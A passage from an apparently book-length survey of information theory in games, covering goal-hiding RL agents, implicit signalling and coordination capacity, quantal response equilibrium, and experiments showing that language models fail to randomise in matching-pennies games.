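In the first game, Alice moves around a 5×5 grid in which the goal is either the top left or the top right corner. She gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct corner and −1 for reaching the other. With β = 0.025, Alice usually steps left or right at once, so her first move reveals the goal. With β = −0.025, she goes straight up for as long as she can before turning. This takes no longer, so she loses no reward by hiding the goal.

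Strouse and colleagues then fixed Alice's policy and trained Bob to reach the same goal while watching her. Bob took about 30% longer when Alice had learned to hide the goal than when she had learned to share it, and she beat him to it more often. When Alice was trained without the extra term, the results fell in between. They trained five versions of Alice for each setting and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported the best Bob's results, so the comparison is a fair test of how well Alice hid the goal from a capable opponent.

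In the second game, two doors each need their own key, but Alice can hide which door is correct by taking a longer route to a master key that opens both. Bob starts closer to the doors, so he can win if he learns early which one is correct. When Alice had no reason to hide, she took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied with her nearly every time. With β = −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of her starting conditions, and Bob then beat or tied with her much less than half the time. This strategy earned her less reward when she was alone but gave her an advantage against Bob, whom she had never met while learning it.

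The method assumes that a penalty in bits reflects how much a leak harms Alice. Strouse and colleagues defend this by noting that when Bob has to guess between two goals, he guesses wrong more often the more uncertain he is. That is true of any single belief, but not of uncertainty averaged over several beliefs. If Alice leaks 0.189 bits as a constant faint hint, Bob guesses right 75% of the time. If she leaks the same amount as an occasional clear hint, he guesses right only 59% of the time. Both leaks receive the same penalty, so training gives Alice no reason to prefer the second kind, although it is much less useful to Bob.

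The measure also doesn't account for Bob's abilities. Strouse and colleagues note that he may be unable to decode everything Alice gives away, so the information is best read as an upper limit on what he can infer. This caution is sensible when Alice doesn't know whom she will face, but it may lead her to take long detours to hide something Bob would never have noticed.

### Sending a signal is not the same as being heard

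A message can carry information without affecting any other agent. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what another agent does. Most measures in use at the time captured only positive signalling.

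Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to play small games in which each could send the other a message without penalty before they both acted. When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents never learned to communicate. In zero-sum games, they cycled between actions instead.

The researchers then drew new payoffs at random in every round, so the agents' interests usually overlapped in part. Both agents could see both sets of payoffs. The messages now seemed to mean something. In games where each agent had two actions, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action averaged 0.202, well above the level for random messages, and one agent appeared to announce its plans clearly.

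But when the researchers changed a message and kept everything else the same, the other agent's behaviour was practically unaffected in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the games with eight actions. In another version, they replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so nothing an agent sent could help it. Each agent's original messages still predicted its own actions almost as well, with a mutual information of 0.198.

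The cause was the design of the networks, in which each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to sort situations by which action to take, and the message reflected this sorting as a by-product. Even when the researchers never trained the part of the network that produced messages, the mutual information was 0.171. When they used separate networks for actions and messages, it fell to 0.028.

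The listeners lost little by ignoring the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs. Lowe and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether changing a message changes behaviour, since messages and actions can be correlated without any communication. They don't claim that this particular failure is common.

Tests for listening can also fail. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always gives the best response, but the payoffs vary, so that the best response to "heads" is heads in half the games and tails in the other half. Across all games, the message and the response are independent, even though the listener relies on the message every time. As with the coin and the coloured light, the dependence appears only when we take the state, here the payoffs, into account.

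Removing the messages isn't a reliable test either. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so an agent may do worse without messages even if the messages carried no information. If agents earn a higher reward when messages are available, that is good evidence that they use them, but agents that have settled on a convention may communicate without earning more.

Signalling without a listener would be risky for agents with opposed goals. The payoffs in matching pennies don't change, so a player can't use them to predict the other's coin. But if a network's messages accidentally revealed its next move, an opponent that learns could exploit them. The comparison between shared and separate networks suggests that using separate networks to produce messages and choose moves would partly remedy this.

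## Coordinating through actions alone

The messages in the previous section had no direct effect on payoffs. Players who can't talk can still signal with their moves, but a move that informs a partner may be a bad move in the game. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (Cuff and Zhao, 2011) gives the example of bridge. A player with no interest in clubs may open with a bid of one club just to tell his partner that he has no dominant suit. But if everyone else passes, his side has to play the hand with clubs as trumps.

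Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman (2003), in *Online Matching Pennies*, worked out how much one player can convey to another in this way.

### A prophet and a follower

Nature tosses a fair coin in every round. Two teammates, the prophet and the follower, choose heads or tails at the same moment, and both win 1 if their choices match each other and the toss. The prophet knows the whole sequence of tosses before the game starts, while the follower sees only past rounds. They can agree on a plan before the prophet learns the sequence, but after that they can communicate only through their moves.

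If the follower could see the prophet's move before choosing, he would copy it and they would win every round. If the prophet saw each toss only as it landed, she would have nothing useful to pass on, and they would win at most half the time. They also win half the time if she knows the future tosses but always plays the winning side, because her moves then give him no information about later tosses.

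A simple plan is to signal in every other round. In odd rounds, the prophet plays the side that nature's coin will show next. In even rounds, both teammates play that side and win. They win an odd round only if her signal and his guess both happen to match the current toss, which has probability 1/4. On average, they win (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625 of the rounds.

*Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes a better plan that uses blocks of three rounds. In each block, the follower plays only the side that will come up at least twice. In three blocks out of four, the tosses split two to one, and the follower is wrong in the odd round. The prophet's move in that round can't change the result, so she uses it to signal the majority side of the next block. The follower also sees the tosses, so he can tell afterwards which of her moves was the signal. If all three tosses are the same, she signals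 in the last round, and they lose that round half the time. The plan wins 17/24 of the rounds, or about 0.708.

### The most they can win

Cuff and Zhao's proof of the upper limit measures the uncertainty in a complete record of the game. Let N be nature's coin, P the prophet's move and F the follower's. Nature's tosses over n rounds contain n bits, and the team's plan turns them into moves, so the complete record also contains exactly n bits. (The team could randomise, but some fixed plan does at least as well as the average.)

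Now read the record one round at a time. The follower's move adds nothing new, because it depends only on earlier rounds. The new information is the pair N and P, which has four possible values. The team wins if both match the follower's move and loses in the other three cases. If the team wins with probability x, the pair is most uncertain when the three losing cases are equally likely, and its entropy is then h(x) + (1 − x) log₂ 3. The record can therefore contain n bits only if

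h(x) + (1 − x) log₂ 3 ≥ 1

If the team won 90% of the rounds, the left side would be 0.63, so the record would be too predictable to contain n fair coin tosses. The two sides are equal at x ≈ 0.8107, and no plan can win more often than that. (Cuff and Zhao give .82, but Finch's more exact figure solves the equation.) The limit also covers plans whose win rate varies between rounds, because the left side is concave in x.

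The same condition can be written as

I(N;F) ≤ H(P|N,F)

The left side is the information the follower has about nature's coin when he plays. The right side is the uncertainty that remains about the prophet's move once both other coins are known. If the prophet always plays the winning side, no uncertainty remains, so the follower can't know anything about the next toss. To inform him, she has to be unpredictable, and being unpredictable in a round he would get right means sometimes losing it on purpose.

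At the optimum, the team loses 6.3% of rounds because only the follower is wrong, 6.3% because only the prophet is, and 6.3% because both are. Each teammate is therefore right 87.4% of the time. The follower has 0.453 bits of information about each toss, and the prophet's moves supply exactly that much.

### How block coding approaches the limit

To get close to 0.8107, the team has to signal about many rounds at once. With blocks of 1,000 rounds, the plan works roughly like this:

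1. Before the game, the teammates write a book of about 2⁴⁵³ random sequences of 1,000 guesses. With that many entries, one of them will probably agree with nature's next 1,000 tosses in about 874 places.
2. During each block, the prophet's moves identify the entry that fits the next block. In the 126 or so rounds that the follower gets wrong, she can play either side. In the other 874, she plays the wrong side about 63 times and chooses where. There are about 2⁴⁵³ ways to do this, enough to identify any entry.
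3. In the next block, the follower plays the guesses in that entry.

They win about 811 rounds in each block after the first. In practice they have to aim slightly lower to leave some slack between the size of the book and the number of patterns, but the slack per round shrinks as the blocks get longer. The free moves carry about 126 bits per block and the deliberate mistakes about 327. Each deliberate mistake loses a round they would otherwise have won, but it carries about 5 bits because the prophet can choose from so many rounds in which to make it.

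| Plan | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|
| No signals | 0.5 |
| Signal in every other round | 0.625 |
| Majority of three | 0.708 |
| Long blocks, signals only in rounds the follower will lose anyway | 0.773 |
| Long blocks, with deliberate mistakes as well | 0.811 |
| One free bit per round | 1 |

The follower can only guess in the first block, but this doesn't matter in a long game. The size of the book is a bigger problem, because nobody could write down 2⁴⁵³ sequences. The plan proves what is possible, but two people couldn't use it. The majority plan needs no book and gets about two-thirds of the possible improvement over a half.

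*Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Neyman, Gossner and Hernandez, 2006) extended the analysis to other payoffs and compared the results with those of free communication. According to Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, this was the first model in which sending information can reduce the payoff because the sender's signals are also her moves. The 2006 paper's two main theorems together show that some plan produces a given joint distribution of the three choices in the long run if and only if the distribution satisfies the information constraint. Wittur proves similar results for games in which the payoff depends on two consecutive rounds, but she constructs plans for only some of the distributions that satisfy her constraints.

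### Other ways to divide the information

Cuff and Zhao made the game harder by letting the follower see only the prophet's past moves, without the tosses or the score. The majority plan then fails because he can't tell which of her moves was the signal, but the best possible average is unchanged. The prophet can sort the sequences she might plausibly play in a block into numbered bins. She then plays a sequence from the bin whose number identifies the next entry in the book, choosing one that matches the current tosses often enough. The follower can work out the bin from her moves alone.

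Finch also describes two games in which each player knows something the other doesn't. In one, nature's coin has four sides, numbered 1 to 4. One player knows in advance whether each toss will be odd, the other knows whether it will be 1 or 2, and both must name the exact side to win. If neither knew anything in advance, they would win a quarter of the time at best. With this knowledge, they can win half the time without signalling. The first player names 1 if the toss will be odd and 4 if it will be even, and the second names 1 if it will be 1 or 2 and 4 otherwise, so they win whenever it is 1 or 4. If they spend one round in three telling each other about the next two tosses, they win 68.75% of the time. The best possible win rate is about 73.4%.

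In the other game, nature tosses two ordinary coins. Each player has to guess one coin but knows only the future tosses of the other. The players want to maximize the average share of guesses that are correct, and the optimum is 0.804. Finch's formula for it is y² + (1 − y)², where h(y) = 1/2 and h is the binary entropy function, so y is about 0.11. One way to understand this is that each player receives half a bit per round, enough to know their own coin with 89% accuracy. They then reverse their guess 11% of the time, which lets them send half a bit back. A guess is correct if the information was right and the player didn't reverse it, or if the information was wrong and the player did, which happens about 1% of the time.

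Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman applied their results to games between finite automata, which are players with a limited number of internal states, and to players with bounded recall, who remember only a fixed number of past rounds. An automaton with m states that ignores other players must start repeating itself within m rounds. A player with enough memory to work out the automaton's future moves has the prophet's knowledge, but a teammate with less memory may not. *The complexity of interacting automata* (Gossner, Hernández and Peretz, 2015) later studied how automata of a given size interact.

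### Matching frequencies

The follower's book solves a more general problem. Suppose something outside the agents' control determines the first agent's action A₁, independently in each round. The first agent can send the second a message of R bits per round, and the second then chooses A₂. The problem is to find how large R must be for the two agents to produce a given joint distribution of A₁ and A₂. *Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) showed that the required R depends on what counts as producing the distribution.

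They call the weaker requirement empirical coordination. Over a long block, the share of rounds in which each pair of actions occurs has to come close to its target probability. The order of the pairs doesn't matter. The agents can achieve this if

R ≥ I(A₁;A₂)

and can't if R is smaller. The reason is the same as for the follower's book. If the second agent's sequence is random, the probability that it fits the first agent's actions is about 2 to the power −n·I(A₁;A₂), so a book needs about as many entries as the reciprocal before one is likely to fit. The message is the number of that entry.

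For example, suppose the first agent is randomly assigned one of k tasks, and the second has to pick a different one, with all the others equally likely. This takes log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits per round. That is 1 bit for two tasks but only 0.0145 bits for a hundred, so with a hundred tasks one bit is enough for almost 70 rounds.

Common randomness doesn't reduce the rate. At least one result of a shared random draw must serve the agents as well as the average over all results, so they could agree on that result in advance and skip the draw.

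Adding a third agent makes the problem harder. Suppose the first agent is randomly assigned one of three tasks, A, B or C, and it sends separate messages to the other two so that each task gets done once. By default, the second agent does B and the third does C. If the first agent has B, it only has to tell the second to switch to A, and if it has C, it only has to tell the third to switch to A. Each message takes 0.918 bits, and the agents can rotate the tasks so that every assignment is equally common.

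Cuff and colleagues found a slightly better scheme. The first agent sends both others a very rough description of its own task, which takes about 0.04 bits, and they use it to choose their defaults. Each message then takes log₂ 3 − log₂ φ, or 0.891 bits, where φ is the golden ratio. Cuff and colleagues prove that this is enough, but not that it is the minimum.

### Why frequencies aren't enough against an opponent

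In the game where two teammates want to match both each other and an opponent, the teammates could alternate, both playing heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones. Their joint actions would have the same frequencies as if they followed secret shared coin flips. But an opponent who notices the pattern plays the opposite side, and the team stops winning.

A long codebook is also vulnerable to an opponent who has a copy. Suppose the first teammate tosses a fair coin in each round and the second uses a codebook to match the coin three times in four. An average of 0.189 bits per round is enough for this, so a book for 1,000 rounds has about 2¹⁸⁹ entries. The opponent can cross out entries just as Even crossed out versions of Odd's policy. After about 189 rounds only one entry is left, so the opponent knows the second teammate's remaining moves and the team wins nothing for the rest of the block.

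Cuff and colleagues call the stricter requirement strong coordination. The whole sequence of actions must be so close to independent draws from the target distribution that no statistical test can reliably tell the two apart. They measure the difference by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities for each sequence. If the total variation is δ, an observer who sees one sequence and starts out thinking both sources equally likely can guess its source correctly with probability at most (1 + δ)/2.

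This also limits what an opponent can gain. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the team's average payoff over the block can't fall more than δ below what it would get from truly independent draws, however the opponent uses the past moves. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the agents' code, as long as it can't see their messages or their common randomness.

### Wyner's common information

Strong coordination takes more bits than empirical coordination if the agents have no common randomness. The message is then the only link between them, so their actions must be independent once the message is known. It plays the part of the hidden cause that accounts for all the dependence in a joint distribution. Its minimum rate is

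C(A₁;A₂) = min I(A₁,A₂;U)

taken over all variables U that make the two actions independent. Wyner introduced this quantity in 1975 and called it common information. It is never smaller than the mutual information, and it is often much larger.

With enough common randomness, the agents again need to send only I(A₁;A₂) bits per round. Cuff (2012), in *Distributed Channel Synthesis*, gives the whole trade-off. If R₀ is the number of bits of common randomness per round, the agents need a U that makes their actions independent and satisfies

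R ≥ I(A₁;U) and R + R₀ ≥ I(A₁,A₂;U)

One of Cuff's examples shows why common randomness reduces communication. The first agent gets a fair coin toss in every round, and the second has to copy it in a random quarter of the rounds and sit out the others. If a shared random list marks the rounds in which the second agent will play, the first sends only those tosses, which takes 0.25 bits per round. Without the list, the message takes 0.811 bits per round, because it has to describe tosses that the second agent may ignore. The list uses 0.811 bits of common randomness per round to save 0.561 bits of communication, so it is worthwhile only if common randomness is easy to obtain.

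The difference is even larger when two agents have to choose different tasks:

| Number of tasks | Message for matching frequencies, bits per round | Message for strong coordination, no common randomness | Common randomness that reduces it to the frequency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 1.848 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 0.0145 | 1.986 | 6.63 |

With two tasks, the second agent has nothing to randomise because only one task is left, but with a hundred it must choose unpredictably among 99. Without common randomness, the best method is to send a message describing a random half of the tasks that includes the first agent's, and have the second agent pick privately from the other half. This method takes almost 2 bits of communication, however long the list of tasks is.

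Wyner's original question was about two agents who don't communicate and whose actions don't depend on anything outside them. C(A₁;A₂) is the amount of common randomness these agents need. For example, if they want two fair coins that match three times in four, the common information is 0.610 bits per round, although the mutual information is only 0.189. The U that achieves this is the shared daily lean from the earlier example, in which both players play heads with probability 0.854 on some days and 0.146 on others. Choosing the lean takes less than one bit per round because, over a long block, the players can pick from a limited list of lean sequences and use their private coins to hide the pattern.

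Gács and Körner studied the opposite problem of how many identical random bits two agents can extract from correlated observations. With these two coins, the agents can't agree with certainty on even one random bit, though producing the coins took 0.610 bits per round.

The mutual information in the team's table therefore measures how dependent the teammates' actions are, and the team needs more secret randomness than that to produce the dependence. With the full common information, the team can achieve strong coordination, which is enough to protect it, but it can use less if it cares only about its average winnings. To guarantee 0.375, the teammates can follow a secret shared coin in half the rounds and toss separate coins in the others, which takes 0.5 bits of shared randomness per round. This works even if the opponent knows which rounds are which. An observer could easily distinguish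 this play from independent draws of a single joint distribution, but the opponent can't exploit the difference.

### When the opponent hears the signals

An opponent who can read the teammates' messages is more dangerous than one who sees only their past actions. *Secure Cascade Channel Synthesis* (2015) considers this case for agents in a chain. It requires the actions to look properly random even to an onlooker who reads every message but doesn't have the common randomness.

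Teammates who signal through their moves risk informing their opponents, who see the same moves. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) gives an example in which a team has to guess its own hidden state after one round of public moves, without revealing the state to the other team. In equilibrium, the team secretly draws one of four joint plans with equal probability, and each plan translates the state into moves differently. The teammates know the plan, so they can recover the state from the moves. To their opponents, who don't know the plan, the moves are uniformly random and independent of the state. The secret plan lets the team coordinate, as the shared coin did, and also lets teammates communicate through public moves.

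The results on rates apply to very long blocks, and researchers are still working out what shorter ones require. Massicot, Cervia and Le Treust (2026), in *Empirical coordination in the finite blocklength regime*, prove how many bits per round are enough to match frequencies in a block of fixed length. For practical use, *Empirical and Strong Coordination via Soft Covering with Polar Codes* (2016) replaces the enormous random codebooks with structured codes for both empirical and strong coordination.

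Larger groups are harder to analyse. Cuff and colleagues conjectured that in any network with unlimited common randomness, strong coordination needs no more communication than empirical coordination. Complete results for strong coordination among many agents are still fairly rare, according to *Multi-terminal Strong Coordination over Noisy Channels with Encoder Co-operation* (2025). In its model, several senders share a noisy channel, and a sender who can overhear another needs less shared randomness to coordinate. *Quantum Coordination and Nonlocal Games* (2026) extends both kinds of coordination to quantum systems, where the agents must also reproduce any entanglement in the target state.

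## Noisy players: theory, people and language models

Unlike the prophet who signals to the follower, whose mistakes are all deliberate, real players also make unintended mistakes because their time, attention and computing power are limited. Economists call this bounded rationality. In matching pennies, one player's errors change what the other should do, so a theory of noisy play has to predict both players' errors together.

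### Payoff plus entropy

David Wolpert's *Information Theory* describes each noisy player with a single number, β. The players choose independently, so their joint behaviour is a product distribution, and each player's policy maximises

β · E[u] + H

E[u] is the player's expected payoff given the other players' policies, and H is the entropy of the player's own policy. (H uses natural logarithms here, so a fair coin has 0.693 units instead of 1 bit.) The larger β is, the more the payoff counts.

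Suppose a player chooses heads with probability p, and heads and tails have expected payoffs u_H and u_T. The player then maximises

β[p·u_H + (1 − p)·u_T] − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β(u_H − u_T)

With any number of actions, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected payoff). Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. If heads earns 1 more than tails, a player with β = 1 plays heads 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 plays it 95% of the time. At β = 0, the player ignores the payoffs and picks at random. As β grows without limit, the players approach a Nash equilibrium.

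The paper justifies the entropy term in two ways. The first takes the view of an outside observer who knows the other players' policies and one player's average payoff, but not that player's policy. Many policies would produce the same average, and the observer should guess the one with the most entropy because it assumes the least beyond the evidence. The second is based on the effort of computation. A precise policy has low entropy and takes effort to work out, so a player with a small β settles for a vaguer one. Wolpert also argues more simply, in *What Information Theory says about Best Response and about Binding Contracts*, that people usually do what seems best but sometimes try other things.

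Ziebart and colleagues applied the same maximum-entropy principle to joint distributions. Here it applies to separate policies, whose independence is assumed rather than derived.

If players are noisy because computation takes effort, as in Wolpert's account, then tossing a fair coin takes the least effort of any policy in matching pennies, and a lazy player behaves randomly. Budinich and Fortnow instead treated coin tosses as the scarce resource, so their lazy player becomes predictable. Which account is more realistic depends on who is playing.

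### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists know the same formula from *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995), which builds on statistical models of how people choose between options. In its model, a random error distorts each action's expected payoff, and the player takes whichever action then looks best. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to how often the others actually choose each action, errors included. If the errors are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly Wolpert's, and a larger β means smaller errors.

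The errors in quantal response equilibrium resemble Harsanyi's small private bonuses, but their size is fitted to the data instead of shrinking to zero.

The difference matters in the game where Even wins x = 5 for matching on heads. If Even plays heads with probability p and Odd with probability q, heads earns Even 8q − 2 more than tails, and earns Odd 2 − 4p more. With the same β for both players, the equilibrium solves

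p = 1/(1 + exp[−β(8q − 2)]) and q = 1/(1 + exp[−β(2 − 4p)])

At β = 1, Even plays heads with probability 0.67 and Odd with probability 0.34.

| β | Even plays heads | Odd plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| no noise (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With noise, Even's bigger prize changes both players' policies, not just Odd's. Even has good reason to favour heads, because a noisy Odd plays heads more than a quarter of the time, which makes heads earn more than tails. At β = 1, both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium. Even earns 0.79 per round instead of 0.5, and Odd earns 0.11 instead of 0, with the extra coming from whoever pays for the bigger prize.

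### How much can a free β fit?

A theory with an adjustable amount of noise may be able to explain anything. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium has this problem unless one makes further assumptions about the errors. For any game, and any policies that give every action some probability, they can construct errors that make those policies an equilibrium.

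For example, suppose tails earns 1 more than heads, but a player chooses heads 90% of the time. The theory can fit this if the error on heads is +1.5 90% of the time and −13.5 the other 10%, with no error on tails. The error averages zero, and heads looks better 90% of the time. Imposing only one restriction, such as independent errors or the same distribution of errors for every action, doesn't prevent this. A good fit in a single game is then no evidence for the theory, however many times people play it.

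But researchers almost always impose both restrictions, and they usually assume the specific distribution that leads to Wolpert's formula. This rules out many patterns of play. In the game with x = 5, if both players have the same β, the possible equilibria form a single curve, along which Even plays heads between 50% and about 67.5% of the time. If each player has a separate β, any combination is possible in which Even plays heads more than half the time and Odd plays heads between a quarter and half the time, but nothing outside those limits. Haile and colleagues recommend keeping the assumptions about errors fixed across related games and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Ordinary matching pennies is useless for this purpose, because both players play heads half the time at every β.

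### What people do

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), people played each game only once. Each type of game had one version in which the Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour well and another in which a change in the payoffs made it fail. In matching pennies, players earned either 40 or 80 cents, except that Even's prize for matching on heads varied. Subtracting 60 cents from each payoff and dividing by 20 gives the payoffs used here, with x equal to 1, 13 and −0.8.

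| Even's prize x | Even plays heads: equilibrium | Even plays heads: people | Odd plays heads: equilibrium | Odd plays heads: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 13 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| −0.8 | 50% | 8% | 90.9% | 80% |

In the symmetric game, people split as evenly as 25 players in each role could. But when the prize changed, nearly all the Evens chose the side with the larger prize instead of staying at 50%. The Odds came fairly close to equilibrium, but they didn't necessarily reason their way to it, since anyone who expects Even to go for a big prize on heads will play tails.

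Goeree and Holt (1999), in *Stochastic game theory*, argued that relaxing the assumption of perfect rationality explains behaviour much better. Here it predicts the right direction, but underestimates the size of the effect if both players have the same β. Even would then play heads at most about 85% of the time at x = 13, and tails at most about 65% of the time at x = −0.8. People did so 96% and 92% of the time.

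Separate values of β for Even and Odd can match the data exactly. At x = 13, they are about 5.7 for Even and 0.9 for Odd, and at x = −0.8, they are about 10 and 0.8. These figures are rough because there were so few players, but it is hard to see why Even should be six or twelve times as precise as Odd when Goeree and Holt assigned the roles at random.

The assumption that players know how often their opponents choose each side is more likely to be the problem. People who meet once have to guess. An Even who thinks Odd is equally likely to choose heads or tails expects heads to earn 6 more than tails at x = 13, and 0.9 less at x = −0.8. An Odd who foresees Even's choice picks the opposite side. Crawford used the same kind of reasoning to explain the deception before D-Day. Goeree and Holt consider models of this reasoning promising, with either a limit on the number of steps or more noise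 at each further step.

Wrong first guesses can't be the whole explanation, because people still favour the bigger prize when they play repeatedly. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Ochs on a similar game. That game was also one of the examples in McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper, according to the software tutorial *Doing statistical game theory*. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber later couldn't fit asymmetric games with one β and proposed a separate one for each player. In later experiments on another asymmetric version of matching pennies, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected the standard assumption about errors, but could fit the data by assuming that players dislike risk. Each of these changes adds a parameter, which makes a good fit weaker evidence for the theory.

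Practice and high stakes seem to help. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) summarises research finding that groups in laboratory experiments often approach the equilibrium frequencies even though individuals don't, and that professional tennis players and penalty takers come closer to the equilibrium mix.

### Language models pick a side

Foster then tested six language models on the same kind of game. He ran three open-weight models on his own hardware: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The other three were the commercial models Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and listed both players' payoffs in dollars, though nobody was paid. It didn't mention equilibrium or randomising.

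The prizes were equivalent to x = 1, 5 and 13. To separate strategy from habit, Foster named the actions with letters and wrote twelve versions of each prompt, varying the letters and their order. He started a new conversation for every decision. At each prize, he collected 1,440 replies per role from each open-weight model and 360 from each commercial one.

These are the percentages of heads at x = 13 when the models reasoned before answering, with and without access to a random number generator:

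| | Even, no generator | Even, generator | Odd, no generator | Odd, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| People (Goeree and Holt) | 96 | – | 16 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
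| Nemotron 3.5 | 96.9 | 52.8 | 46.9 | 30.6 |

Without the generator, every model followed its own prize when playing Even, as people did. Haiku's figures are almost the same as those of the students in Virginia. Some of this resemblance between models and people may come from training data that describes the students. At a base prize of $100, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 27% of its Even replies at x = 13 and in 42% at x = 5. The other models almost never did, so training data can't easily explain the resemblance for all six models.

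Noise doesn't explain these choices well. At x = 5, quantal response equilibrium predicts that Odd plays heads between 25% and 50% of the time, even with a separate β for each player. Four of the six models played heads less than 25% of the time, and Gemini never did. Foster finds that the step-by-step account fits Gemini's choices better. As Even, Gemini judged that Odd would play heads often enough to make the big prize worth pursuing. As Odd, it expected Even to pursue the prize and always played tails, although this belief and the one it held as Even can't both be right about the same pair of players.

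A model that chose each action half the time wasn't necessarily mixing, either. At x = 1, Gemma 4 as Even chose the first action listed in all 1,440 replies. Half the prompts listed heads first, so it chose heads half the time, but anyone who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

### What reasoning changes

Foster could switch reasoning off in the open-weight models. With reasoning off, their answers varied more, and at x = 13 Qwen3.8 played heads as Even 65% of the time instead of 99%. But much of the variation depended on the wording of the prompt. Qwen3.8 was 29 percentage points less likely to choose an action called J than one called F, and Nemotron was 48 points more likely to choose Z than W.

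A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature makes that distribution flatter or more concentrated. Temperature works like 1/β in Wolpert's formula, but it acts on the model's scores for words, not on the payoffs of actions. Raising the temperature moved the models towards 50% heads, whether or not that was the equilibrium. When Gemma 4 played Odd at x = 13, its share of heads rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium of 12.5%.

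Reasoning made the models better at calculating the equilibrium but less likely to mix. Foster read 28 replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 in the games with bigger prizes. In every one, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. When playing Odd, a model often chose tails because the equilibrium gave tails the larger probability. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose heads.

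This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the prompt stated that the two players would never meet again, and strangers who play a single round have no obvious reason to toss a coin. The argument fails when an opponent can observe other replies from the same model, because Gemma 4's choices across a thousand conversations are predictable as a group in a way that the choices of a thousand strangers, each with their own reasons, may not be.

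### Failing to carry out a mix

A model that plays heads every time may have chosen the wrong policy, or it may have chosen the right one and failed to carry it out. The frequencies seen in a game could result from either failure. To tell them apart, an experimenter can remove the game and tell the model which probabilities to use.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) did this with eight earlier models. They asked for a "1" with probability p and a "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times in separate calls. The models nearly always gave the more likely answer, which was "0" when p was 49% and "1" when p was above 50%. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum made almost no difference.

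More realistic tasks produced the same failure. In one, a model had to assign a fragment of genetic code to one of two genes that it matched equally well. Earlier, 1,000 fragments had come from gene A and 1,500 from gene B, so the model should choose A 40% of the time to reflect the true proportions. All five models given this problem reached that conclusion but still chose B almost every time.

Yang and Zhang also used an asymmetric version of matching pennies, in which the matching player wins or loses $1.50 after choosing heads and $1 after choosing tails. In equilibrium, that player chooses heads 40% of the time. The models could work out the right mix but didn't play it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again behaved like switches, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were wrong in less regular ways.

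When the researchers disguised a similar game as a contest between a startup and an established company, the models were less likely to look for an equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the startup would want the bigger prize, that its rival would expect this, and that the startup should therefore choose the other product. It stopped there, although the rival could have anticipated that choice too.

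Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with one correct answer teaches models to avoid random responses. This is plausible, but their experiments don't compare models before and after such training. Foster shows that reasoning can make the problem worse in the same model. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8 missed the stated probabilities by an average of 9.1 percentage points. With reasoning on, it missed by 18.4 points because it always chose the likelier action when the probabilities were unequal.

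The newer models in Foster's study were no better overall. When reasoning, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely action, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. Even when told to choose each action half the time, Luna chose the one named first in the instruction 84% of the time.

### Showing a model its past choices

Foster tested whether models can't mix because they don't know what they chose before. The models made ten decisions in a row while seeing a list of their earlier choices. With probabilities of one half, five of the six models chose each action about half the time, but they did it by alternating. They switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time.

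Gemma 4 chose each action exactly five times in each of its 48 sequences. A fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of them. When told to choose one action a third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of the 48 sequences. Independent draws would again give about 12. Three frontier models and Nemotron kept choosing the likelier action nearly every time despite the record.

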